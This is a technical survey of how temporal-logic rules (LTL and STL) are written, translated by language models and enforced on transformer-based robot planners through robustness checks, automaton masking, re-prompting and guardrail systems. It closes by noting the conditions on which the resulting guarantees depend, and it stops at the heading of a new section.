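# Temporal-Logic Constraints in Transformer-Based Robot Planners: Enforcement, Real-Time Cost and the Limits of the Guarantees

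## Transformer planners, temporal logic and what a hard guarantee promises

A transformer-based robot planner is a neural network, built on the same architecture as large language models, that chooses a robot's actions from camera images and a plain-language instruction. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order and timing of events, such as "never enter this zone" or "reach the charger within 150 steps". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to state what a running program must do, and roboticists later adopted it for controllers. Researchers who combine the two study how a robot can keep such a rule exactly when the network choosing its actions was trained without it.

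Training alone does not ensure that a planner satisfies a constraint. In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) placed random forbidden regions in simulated houses and ran three navigation policies without enforcement. The policies stayed out of the regions in 72 to 77 percent of episodes, presumably mostly by luck, since nothing in the images or the instruction marked the regions.

### From images and a sentence to a movement

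*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) describes a simulated household robot instructed to "find an alarm clock". One clock is in the bedroom and another is in the bathroom. Separately from the instruction, the robot must stay out of the bedroom, reach its charging station within 150 time steps, and remain docked there for 10 steps.

The robot runs a transformer policy called FLaRe. At each time step the policy receives the instruction together with the history of images and past actions. It converts all of this into lists of numbers called tokens. The transformer's layers then repeatedly update each token with information from the others, and the last layer produces one score, or logit, for every action the robot can take. With $z_i$ as the score of action $i$, the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

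$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To navigate, the robot can only drive 0.2 m forward or back, or turn 30° or 6° left or right. The software draws one action at random according to the probabilities, the robot executes it, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

Good training falls short of a guarantee partly because the policy draws its actions at random. If the policy gives rule-breaking actions a 1 percent probability at every step, the chance of drawing at least one over 150 steps is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78 percent. Masking removes this source of violations by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the draw.

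Robot arms need finer control than six moves allow. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and a natural-language instruction and outputs robot actions, usually as several continuous numbers per time step. Engineers tend to build one by fine-tuning a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, on robot demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the common design as an encoder that turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, a language-model backbone that processes them along with the instruction, and an output module that produces the actions. It reports that the open-weight models have one to seven billion parameters. A month later, *ScaleVLA* (2026) extended the design to 552 billion parameters.

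Modern VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future actions, in one pass through the network. According to *Physical AI*, chunks limit the build-up of errors, make the motion smoother and spread the computation of that pass over $H$ control steps. However, the later actions in a chunk are based on an image that is already old when the robot executes them.

*ActionCache* (2026) sorts VLAs by the two main ways of generating a chunk. Autoregressive models generate it one token at a time. The simplest scheme divides each action dimension into 256 bins and uses one token per dimension at each step, so a 16-step chunk for an arm with seven dimensions takes 112 tokens. Each token has a probability but fixes only one coordinate of one action. Ruling out a forbidden movement is therefore harder than for the household robot, where each entry in the list is a whole move.

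The other family, which uses diffusion or the related method of flow matching, has no such list at all. In *ScaleVLA* the output module starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and shapes it into a chunk. During training it receives mixtures of noise and a demonstrated chunk $A$,

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it follows its own predicted direction in four steps, while the large backbone runs only once per chunk. What comes out is a block of real numbers, and a method that enforces a rule has to change the numbers themselves.

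### Writing the rule down: LTL and STL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as "the robot is in the bedroom". A labelling function maps each state to the propositions true in it, and so turns a run of the robot into a sequence of labels. Formulas combine propositions with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "implies" ($\Rightarrow$), and add operators for time. Leaving out their time windows, the discrete-time definitions of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, come to this at position $i$ of the sequence:

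- $G\,p$, "always $p$", holds if $p$ is true at every position $j \ge i$.
- $F\,p$, "eventually $p$", holds if $p$ is true at some position $j \ge i$.
- $p\,U\,q$, "$p$ until $q$", holds if $q$ is true at some position $j \ge i$ and $p$ is true at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

There is also a "next" operator, for the position $i+1$. Operators nest, and this gives the notation most of its reach. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, must never be in the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once:

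$$GF\,O_1 \;\wedge\; GF\,O_2 \;\wedge\; G(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \;\wedge\; F\,B$$

The pair $GF$ reads "at every moment, a visit still lies ahead", which amounts to infinitely many visits.

Definitions of "until" vary, and in the one that Yüksel and Aksaray use, $p$ must still hold at the instant $q$ becomes true. This makes no difference to "stay off the charger until you have checked the stove", because the charger and the stove are in different places. But it makes "keep the gripper closed until it is open" impossible to satisfy, because the gripper would have to be closed and open at once. Anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another should check which definition the new tool uses.

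LTL suits plans made of named steps, such as "Fetch the mug, then go to the kitchen", which gives an order but no coordinates. Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one by one and tracks progress through the rule. Three states are enough for the two-offices part of the example.

Positions and deadlines fit LTL less well. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, trace the difficulty to three features of the classical framework: time is a sequence without durations, states are discrete, and the answer is yes or no. LTL can still express a deadline of 150 steps by nesting "next" 150 times, but the formula becomes unwieldy, and Wang and colleagues note that this adds algorithmic complexity. Kapoor and colleagues claim that Boolean LTL cannot encode numeric bounds such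 as "within 0.1 m of the goal". That seems a little too strong, since the labelling function could measure the distance and output a proposition called "near the goal". But the proposition would not record the distance. A miss by a millimetre and a miss by five metres would get the same label, so software could not use it to rank two candidate actions that both miss.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds durations and real-valued states, though in its original form it still answers only yes or no. Its elementary conditions, or predicates, are inequalities over real-valued signals such as position, and its operators have time windows. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every time from $a$ to $b$ from now", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some time from $a$ to $b$ from now". The household rule becomes

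$$\varphi_1 = F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,\text{Charger} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Bedroom}.$$

Read from the outside in, the docking part requires the robot to be on the charger at some step no later than 150 and to stay there for the next 10 steps. Deciding whether the formula holds may require all 160 steps, a length called the formula's horizon.

### Robustness, worked through four steps

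To the verdict of true or false, later work on STL added a number called the robustness of a trajectory, written $\rho$. It is positive if the formula holds and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size shows by how much. The computation follows the structure of the formula. For a predicate of the form $g(x) < d$, the definitions in Yüksel and Aksaray come to this in discrete time:

$$
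\begin{aligned}
\rho(g(x)<d,\;t) &= d - g(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\;t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\;t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\psi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\,\min_{t''\in[t,t']}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)
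\end{aligned}
$$

"And" takes the minimum because a conjunction is only as safe as its least safe part. "Always" also takes the minimum because it applies "and" across every moment in the time window, while "eventually" takes the maximum because it applies "or" across those moments.

For regions on a floor plan, a natural value for the predicate is the signed distance, which Fainekos and Pappas (2009) use in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. It is the distance to the region's boundary, positive inside the region and negative outside. In this example, the bedroom is the area with $x \ge 1$ and $y \ge 1$, in metres, and the charger is a disc of radius 0.25 m centred at (1.4, 0.7). The robot drives in a straight line past the corner of the bedroom, moving 0.2 m per step.

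| Step | Position | $\rho$ of "not in the bedroom" | $\rho$ of "on the charger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.7) | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At step 0 the nearest point of the bedroom is its corner, 0.4 m away in one direction and 0.3 m in the other, so the distance is 0.50 m. The rule "always outside the bedroom and eventually on the charger" is evaluated over steps 0 to 3. "Always" takes the minimum of the bedroom column, 0.30, "eventually" takes the maximum of the charger column, 0.05, and "and" takes the smaller of the two. So $\rho = 0.05$, which means the trajectory satisfies the rule, with a thin margin that comes from the docking. If the robot had stood 5 cm inside the bedroom at any of the four steps, that entry and the final result would both be −0.05, however well the robot docked.

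The sign of the robustness value is dependable, but its size needs careful interpretation, even before it is used as a margin against sensor error. A single value at one moment sets the whole number, so the same path would still score 0.05 if the bedroom were three metres further away. If a rule combines metres from a wall with degrees of heading, the robustness is the smaller of the two figures, so it depends on the choice of units. It also doesn't measure time to spare. Donzé and Maler point out that a signal that barely meets its deadline can have the same robustness as one that meets it early, and they define a separate measure for shifts in time. Yüksel and Aksaray accept only positive values, whereas Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfaction.

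All of this also applies only to the sampled positions. Suppose the robot cuts the corner diagonally, from (0.95, 1.08) to (1.09, 0.94). Both points are outside the bedroom, by 5 and 6 cm, but the line between them passes through it for about 4 cm. Fainekos and Pappas study when a check on samples is also valid for continuous time. The main condition is that the signal must not deviate between samples by more than the robustness value. With straight moves of 0.2 m, every point of the path is within 0.1 m of a sample, so a clearance above 0.1 m is enough. The path in the table has that clearance, but the diagonal path does not.

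### Safety, liveness and what the first part of a run can prove

A robot has to act before its trajectory is complete, so it matters whether the steps so far can already violate a property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard formal distinction between safety and liveness properties, treating a property as a set of permitted infinite runs. In a safety property, every run that violates it has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can repair. In a liveness property, every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

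"Never enter the bedroom" is a safety rule. If the robot enters at step 40, it has broken the rule, and no later step can undo that. "Eventually dock", without a deadline, is a liveness rule. Even after a million steps away from the charger, the robot might dock on the next one, so no prefix of the trajectory can show that the rule is violated, though a prefix that contains a docking shows that it is satisfied. A monitor is a program that reads the trajectory so far and reports "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". It can therefore never report "violated" for "eventually dock", and for the rule requiring the office robot's endless visits, it can only report "undecided".

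The deadline makes all of $\varphi_1$, including the docking requirement, a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition. If the robot has not completed its stay and is off the charger at step 150, $\varphi_1$ can no longer be satisfied, and the violation occurs at an identifiable step. Robotics papers often use "safety" more narrowly. Yüksel and Aksaray, for example, reserve the term for conditions that must hold at every step and treat deadlines separately.

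The narrower usage is useful in practice because the formal definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including ones no robot could drive. A robot that moves at most 0.2 m per step can cover only 6 m in 30 steps. If it is 7 m from the charger at step 120 and must arrive by step 150, it can no longer get there in time, but a monitor that ignores its top speed will report "undecided" until step 150. Looking one step ahead is enough to stop a robot at the bedroom door, but not to detect early that it will miss the deadline.

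Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "$p$ until $q$" requires that $p$ never fail before $q$ arrives, which is safety, and that $q$ eventually arrive, which is liveness. Kapoor and colleagues restrict themselves to safety, so they keep only the first requirement. Their ordering rule reads "avoid region 2 until you reach region 1, or avoid region 2 forever". The two parts also need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of moves left to the dock.

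### A guarantee is a proof with conditions

A hard guarantee is a proof that every executed trajectory satisfies the specification, provided the stated assumptions hold. Test results do not provide such a proof. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which seeks a proof covering all executions, from falsification, which searches for a violation and guarantees nothing if it finds none.

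In a typical example, Yüksel and Aksaray prove that their method always satisfies the STL formula if the real robot moves exactly as the motion model predicts and a backup controller could satisfy the formula from the starting state. At each step, the policy may draw only actions that leave the backup controller able to satisfy the formula in time. Since the robot lands where the model predicted, the backup controller can still do so from the next state, and the same reasoning applies at every step until the end of the horizon.

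The theorem's conclusion covers only the formula. Finding the alarm clock is not part of $\varphi_1$, so the theorem would hold for a robot that docked on time but never found it. In the experiments, all 200 simulated runs in each configuration followed a rule to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others. But the task success rate of SPOC, a policy trained purely by imitation, fell from 81.5 percent to 71.5 percent with one backup controller and to 59.0 percent with another.

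Proofs of this type usually rest on five assumptions, and papers do not always state all of them.

- The formula says what people meant. $\varphi_1$ forbids the bedroom through step 160 and no longer. In the simulation a run may last 500 steps, and after the horizon the policy acts freely again, so a robot that strolls into the bedroom at step 161 has kept the guarantee.
- The software knows the true state. The policy works from images, but the predicates need coordinates. Kapoor and colleagues list accurate localisation among the limitations of their method, and Yüksel and Aksaray assume a static house with a known floor plan.
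- The motion model is accurate. The claim in *SafeDec* is that actions "provably satisfy" the formula "under assumed dynamics", and the dynamics in question are a simplified model of a wheeled robot. The proof is exact about the model. How far it carries over to the machine is an empirical question.
- The check finishes in time. This condition is easy to miss because the mathematics hides it: in a discrete-time model nothing moves until the software has chosen an action. A real robot keeps rolling while the computer works.
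- Some allowed action always remains. A slow robot that can turn on the spot nearly always has one where the rule is only to stay out of a region, since turning does not change its position. A car at speed may have none, because braking and steering can both come too late. In the method of Yüksel and Aksaray the other assumptions ensure that an allowed action exists. If the motion model is wrong the set can become empty, and the robot then follows the backup controller without any proof that it will succeed.

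## Writing the rule and enforcing it on a symbolic plan

Every guarantee about a formula depends on the formula being the right one, and even short rules are easy to get wrong. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, start from the requirement "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". Suppose the user wants the kitchen first. An engineer might write

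$$F(\text{kitchen} \wedge F\,\text{office}),$$

which requires a moment in the kitchen with a moment in the office after it. But a robot that looks into the office, drives to the kitchen and then returns to the office also satisfies this formula. Keeping the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen takes a second clause:

$$F(\text{kitchen} \wedge F\,\text{office}) \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{office}\;U\;\text{kitchen}).$$

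Engineers can avoid rediscovering such repairs by starting from templates. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and condensed them into 22 patterns, each with a name, a statement of intent and a formula to fill in. They then gathered 1,251 existing specifications, of which the patterns could express 1,154. The table below shows common rules in this style, where $X$ is the "next" operator.

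| Rule | Formula | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: never enter $a$ | $G\,\neg a$ | Impossible to satisfy if the robot starts in $a$ |
| Geofence: stay inside $s$ | $G\,s$ | Impossible to satisfy if the robot starts outside $s$ |
| Order: no $b$ before $a$ | $\neg b\;U\;a$ | The robot must also reach $a$ at some point |
| Order, with no duty to reach $a$ | $(\neg b\;U\;a) \vee G\,\neg b$ | A robot that visits neither place satisfies it |
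| No return: after leaving $a$, stay away | $G\big((a \wedge X\neg a) \Rightarrow X\,G\,\neg a\big)$ | A jittery position estimate at the boundary counts as leaving |
| Response: after $p$, do $q$ | $G(p \Rightarrow F\,q)$ | There is no deadline for $q$ |

Rules that count are much clumsier to write, because LTL has no counter. One household rule in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) allows a robot to visit the hallway at most three times. The formula has to describe each arrival and departure in turn, so the hallway proposition appears in it 13 times.

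### Translation by language models

Most people who instruct robots will never write a formula, so researchers have language models translate their instructions into formulas. This works well for LTL with a small vocabulary of places and objects. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. et al., 2025) has the model write a short Python program that calls functions such as "and" and "eventually", and running the program produces the formula. Any syntax error appears as an ordinary programming error, which the model can then try to fix. With GPT-4o, the method correctly translated between 98.9 and 99.9 percent of instructions on three datasets of drone, cleaning and pick-up commands.

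Rabiei and colleagues also tested 45 instructions on a real wheeled robot. It completed every task whose instruction named the objects, including those that specified a visiting order, but only seven of the ten where the goal had to be inferred, such as "It's valentine's day and I have no date. Let's watch a romcom." All the formulas were syntactically correct, including the three that made the robot do the wrong thing.

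Accuracy is far lower for STL, where the model also has to get numbers and time windows right. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 28,880 engineering requirements in English and Chinese, 73 percent of which involve some calculation. For example, the model has to convert "within half an hour" to the window $[0, 1800]$ in seconds, and 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. Their model has four billion parameters and uses small calculation tools for the arithmetic. Its formula matched the reference for 51 percent of the English requirements, compared with 31 percent for DeepSeek-V4, 26 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 percent for GPT-5.4.

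Much of that gap arises because the automatic comparison rejects some formulas that mean the same as the reference but are written differently. When people judged 100 English samples by meaning, Ye and colleagues' model and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 53 percent and DeepSeek-V4 scored 50. A separate set of about 200 handwritten requirements gave almost the same figures. The requirements come from aircraft, cars and factories as well as robots, and newer models may do better. Still, a method that gets about half of its formulas wrong can only produce drafts.

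A translator small enough to run on the robot can also do without free text generation. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a classifier with about 421 million parameters that builds an LTL formula from the top down. At each open position it picks one symbol from the allowed operators and places. For a rule that bars the robot from parking lot 2 after every visit to street 5 until it reaches house 4, the classifier needs five passes through the network to produce

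$$G\big(\text{street}_5 \Rightarrow (\neg\text{lot}_2\;U\;\text{house}_4)\big).$$

Each operator opens exactly as many positions as it needs, so the result is always well formed. On a benchmark of commands for a mining rover, this approach made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model and used about a tenth of the running time and energy. A well-formed formula can still be wrong, so Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if exactly the same sequences satisfy it and the intended formula. A benchmark supplies the intended formula, but a user's kitchen does not, so somebody has to read the translation to check it.

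### How well people check formulas

Papers on temporal logic often describe formulas as interpretable because every symbol has a fixed meaning. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can use them to predict what a robot might do. The 55 participants came mostly from the general public, with a few formal-methods experts. Each participant saw ten pairs of a game map and an STL specification, and for each pair had to decide whether every path that satisfied the specification would win the game. A blue agent wins if it reaches a target within 30 steps and never comes within one space of the stationary red players.

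One group answered directly, another had to draw example paths first, and a third had to draw them while software rejected any path that violated the specification. The groups reached 62, 66 and 67 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent, and the differences were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. When the software did not check the drawings, 34 percent of them violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

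*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 62 participants judged specifications by choosing among three answers. They were right 45 percent of the time. They leaned towards calling specifications valid, which is the more dangerous error because it puts bad rules into service. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

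Participants in both experiments had to imagine every path a specification allows on a particular map, which is harder than proofreading. In the 2024 study, the specifications had between 43 and 97 symbols. A computer could have checked them by exhaustive search, since winning the game is easy to program, but the researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to program, such as looking out for cyclists. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an engineer can check $G\,\neg\text{Bedroom}$, but they are a good reason not to treat an expert's approval of a long formula as proof that it is right.

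Software that generates examples may help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows users example signals for a draft formula so that they can see where the formula differs from what they meant and revise it. Even the researchers, who have a background in logic, found it useful for correcting their own formulas about driving. Drawing examples by hand did not help Hurley's participants much, but people tend to draw the cases they have already thought of, and a generator can produce others.

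### From formula to automaton

To enforce a formula while a plan is being written, software needs to know after each step which obligations remain. An automaton keeps track of this, and for "avoid R2 until R1 is reached", or $\neg R_2\;U\;R_1$, it is small enough to build by hand. The construction uses an identity that splits "until" into a condition on the present and a condition on everything from the next step onwards:

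$$p\;U\;q \;\equiv\; q \,\vee\, \big(p \wedge X(p\;U\;q)\big).$$

Substituting the two regions gives

$$\neg R_2\;U\;R_1 \;\equiv\; R_1 \,\vee\, \big(\neg R_2 \wedge X(\neg R_2\;U\;R_1)\big).$$

The robot's current position then determines what remains to be satisfied. R1 and R2 do not overlap, so there are three cases. If the robot is in R1, the right-hand side is true and no obligation remains. If it is in neither region, $R_1$ is false and $\neg R_2$ is true, so the original rule must be satisfied from the next step. If it is in R2, both sides of the "or" are false and nothing can repair the violation. These cases become the automaton's three states, named "free", "waiting" and "broken" respectively.

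| Current state | Robot enters neither region | Robot enters R1 | Robot enters R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Waiting | Free | Broken |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A Büchi automaton, the standard type for LTL, accepts any infinite run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here only "free" is accepting, so a robot that waits forever without reaching R1 violates the rule. In the milder version, which doesn't require the robot to reach R1, "waiting" is also accepting and the table stays the same. A finite plan passes if it ends in an accepting state.

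Here, a plan is a list of destinations chosen from R1, R2 and R3. From the start state, R2 leads to "broken", while R1 and R3 are allowed. Once the plan contains R1, every destination is allowed.

When there are several rules, a step can break none of them and still make the plan impossible to complete, so checking only for broken rules is not enough. Suppose R1 is a sterile laboratory and R3 is a dusty workshop, and a further rule bars the robot from the laboratory once it has been in the workshop: $G(R_3 \Rightarrow G\,\neg R_1)$. A visit to R3 at the start breaks neither rule, but the robot must still reach R1 and is no longer allowed to enter it. Software detects this by combining the rules into one automaton and checking whether any path leads from the new state to an accepting one.

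| Plan so far | Allowed next | Forbidden next |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | R1 | R2 (wrong order), R3 (makes R1 unreachable) |
| R1 | R1, R2, R3 | None |
| R1, R3 | R2, R3 | R1 |
| R1, R3, R2 | R2, R3 | R1 |

This check covers the logic of the rules but not the layout of the building. If the only door to R1 is inside R2, the automaton still has a path to acceptance, but the robot cannot follow it.

### Masking a language model's plan

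*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) applies automata to plans that a language model writes one step at a time. In its opening example, a drone must visit the rooms on two floors of a building under five constraints. GPT-4 schedules the black room fifth and the orange room seventh, although the instructions forbid visiting the black room before the orange one. It also schedules both the purple and blue rooms after the green one, when the instructions allow only one of them.

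SELP (Safe Efficient LLM Planner) first uses a fine-tuned language model to translate the instructions into LTL, and standard software turns the formula into a Büchi automaton. A second language model then proposes the next step of the plan. If the step leads to a state with no path to acceptance, the software masks it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. In one example, the planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, but the rule requires B before A. Removing A and dividing the other probabilities by 0.25 raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

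The tests used 500 tasks in each of two simulated settings, with one to five constraints per task. In one setting a drone toured a twelve-room building, and in the other a robot arm sorted coloured blocks into boxes. The table shows the satisfaction rate and the average time to produce a plan. Exhaustive search looks through all the plans that the automaton accepts, and fails only when it exceeds the 300-second limit.

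| Method | Drone: satisfaction | Drone: planning time | Arm: satisfaction | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip (GPT-4 with re-prompting) | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

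Masking therefore added about 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It also added a few seconds of planning time and made the drone's flights about 8 percent longer. The two language models have seven billion parameters each, so their advantage over GPT-4 comes from fine-tuning and the automaton rather than from size.

Masking removes every step that contradicts the formula, yet the success rates stop short of 100 percent. In the drone tests, every SELP plan visited all the required rooms, so the 4.8 percent that failed did so by breaking a constraint. One possible cause is a wrong formula, but the translator was right for 98.0 percent of the drone instructions, so its errors would explain less than half of the failures if both figures count whole tasks. Another possible cause is that some plans stop before reaching an accepting state. Checking that such a state is still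 reachable is enough for a step in the middle, but the last step has to end in one. Wu and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause.

Their opening figure also shows how easily a formula can go wrong. It writes the rule about the green room as "$G\,\text{green} \Rightarrow \dots$", without brackets around the implication. Under the usual operator precedence, the condition applies only to a drone that is in the green room at every moment, so any drone that leaves the room satisfies the rule automatically. The error may appear only in the figure.

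### When a vote among translations helps

To reduce translation errors, Wu and colleagues have a language model restate each command in 20 ways and translate each restatement ten times. Software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, so that two spellings of the same rule count as one candidate, and selects the largest group. The argument is that a model with over 50 percent accuracy "can provide high confidence in correctness through majority voting".

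This is true if the errors are independent. With $n$ independent translations, each correct with probability $p$, the probability that more than half are correct is

$$P_n = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $n = 200$, this is more than 99 percent. The correct formula can win with fewer than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many groups.

But 200 translations of one sentence by the same model are not independent. Each restatement produces ten of them, and all 200 share the original wording and the model's biases. Suppose half of the commands are easy and the model translates them correctly 90 percent of the time. The other half are hard, and it translates them correctly 30 percent of the time, with all the wrong translations of a command giving the same formula. A single translation is then right 60 percent of the time on average. Voting selects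 the most frequent translation of each command, so the easy commands come out almost always right and the hard ones almost always wrong, and accuracy falls to about 50 percent.

The published results lie between these extremes. Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 percent on the drone instructions and from 87.4 to 95.2 percent on the arm instructions, though the restatements may account for part of the gain. If the errors had been independent, 200 votes at the initial accuracies would have left practically no mistakes, but 2.0 and 4.8 percent of the formulas were still wrong, presumably because the model kept making the same mistake. On two older datasets of crowdworkers' sentences, voting removed only slightly more than half of the errors.

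Voting also doesn't resolve ambiguity. If a user says "visit the kitchen and the office" but wants the kitchen first, all 200 translations might still leave the order open, and the vote would be unanimous. A close split, such as 110 to 90, would be a good reason to ask the user, but SELP uses the larger group regardless.

### Re-prompting, retrying and replacing the plan

Masking requires access to the planner's probabilities, which commercial model APIs often do not provide. Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip needs only the planner's text. An automaton monitors the plan and rejects any step that would violate a rule. A language model then explains the violation in plain English, and the planner replans with the explanation in its prompt. Without the explanation, the planner is likely to suggest a similar step. The automaton also treats stopping as an action and rejects it while an obligation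 such as "visit the statue later" is still open.

The system also has a human expert check each formula before use, which improved the results when Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with up to five constraints. The constraint satisfaction rate was 56 percent when the constraints were only part of the prompt. With Safety Chip and unchecked formulas, it was 84 percent in navigation tasks and 94 percent in object-handling tasks. Expert-checked formulas raised it to 100 percent in both. They also raised the task success rate from 76 and 88 percent to 98 percent, because a mistranslated rule can block harmless actions.

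On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints, Safety Chip again satisfied every constraint, with a task success rate of 98 percent. When the constraints were only in the prompt, the satisfaction rate was 34 percent overall and zero with more than five constraints. The experiment assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, and the monitor had access to the true state of every object.

For rules with deadlines, *T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses STL and checks a draft plan in three stages. One language model proposes a sequence of waypoints, a second assigns a time to each, and a third writes a program that steers the robot along them. After each stage, software computes the robustness of the result. If the value is negative, the software sends the result back for another attempt, with a record of what failed. With GPT-4o, the method succeeded in 84 to 92 percent of tasks across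 three simulated settings. AutoTAMP, an earlier system that translates the instruction into STL and passes the formula to a conventional planner, succeeded in 50 to 61 percent.

That comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because Li and Zhao gave it formulas that people had checked, while they report that most of AutoTAMP's failures came from its own translations. Their other ablation is more informative. In a setting where the robot must collect keys in the right order to open doors, removing the STL formula from the waypoint planner's prompt cut the success rate from 96 to 22 percent. So the formula was useful as an instruction to the model as well as a test of its output.

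Retrying gives a weaker guarantee than masking. A plan that passes the check satisfies the formula at the points where the software evaluated it, but the planner may not produce an acceptable plan within a given number of attempts. The steering program has to pass a library of test cases, which is good engineering practice but does not prove that it handles other cases correctly.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, whose designers start with general rules in plain language, such as "do not harm humans". A separate language model, which does not receive the user's messages, combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes LTL formulas about specific places and objects. It writes a formula about people only when a person enters the map. An automaton then checks the proposed plan. If it accepts the plan, the robot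 carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the safety formula replaces the proposal as the specification for the robot's behavior.

In tests designed to provoke unsafe plans, RoboGuard reduced the share that the robot carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent, without interfering with safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the replacement plan as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the published algorithm either keeps the entire proposal or falls back on the safety formula alone. Their theorem states that the resulting plan always satisfies that formula. The remaining failures again came from translation, where the language model had written the wrong formula or none at all.

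### The motion between the steps

All of these plan checks depend on how much of the robot's movement the plan describes. For example, the plan "R3, then R1" passes a check against the rule "avoid R2 until R1 is reached" because the automaton reads only the labels R3 and R1. But if the shortest route from R3 to R1 goes through R2, a robot that takes it breaks the rule while following the plan. The automaton would reject the plan if it included "pass through R2", but a planner that outputs only destinations leaves that step out.

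One remedy is to plan the route and track the rule together. Rabiei and colleagues divide the map into small cells and search over pairs $(x, q)$, where $x$ is a cell and $q$ is a state of the automaton. A move to a neighbouring cell is possible only if the way is clear, and each cell's label updates the automaton. The A* algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight that ends in an accepting state. Because every cell on the route updates the automaton, the search checks any shortcut through R2 against the rule.

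On a benchmark of 150 game maps, this method reached all the objectives in 79 percent of tests, compared with 8 percent when GPT-4o planned the path directly. In some of the failures, no valid route existed, for example because the only way to the first objective led through the third, which the formula allowed only later. A check of the list of objectives alone would have passed those plans.

Even a path of cells leaves timing and exact motion to a controller, which may cut a corner or drift into the next cell. The plan determines even less of the motion when a learned policy carries out the steps. Given "go to R1", a vision-language-action model generates its own route from camera images, without any information about the automaton.

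## Training the planner to follow a formula

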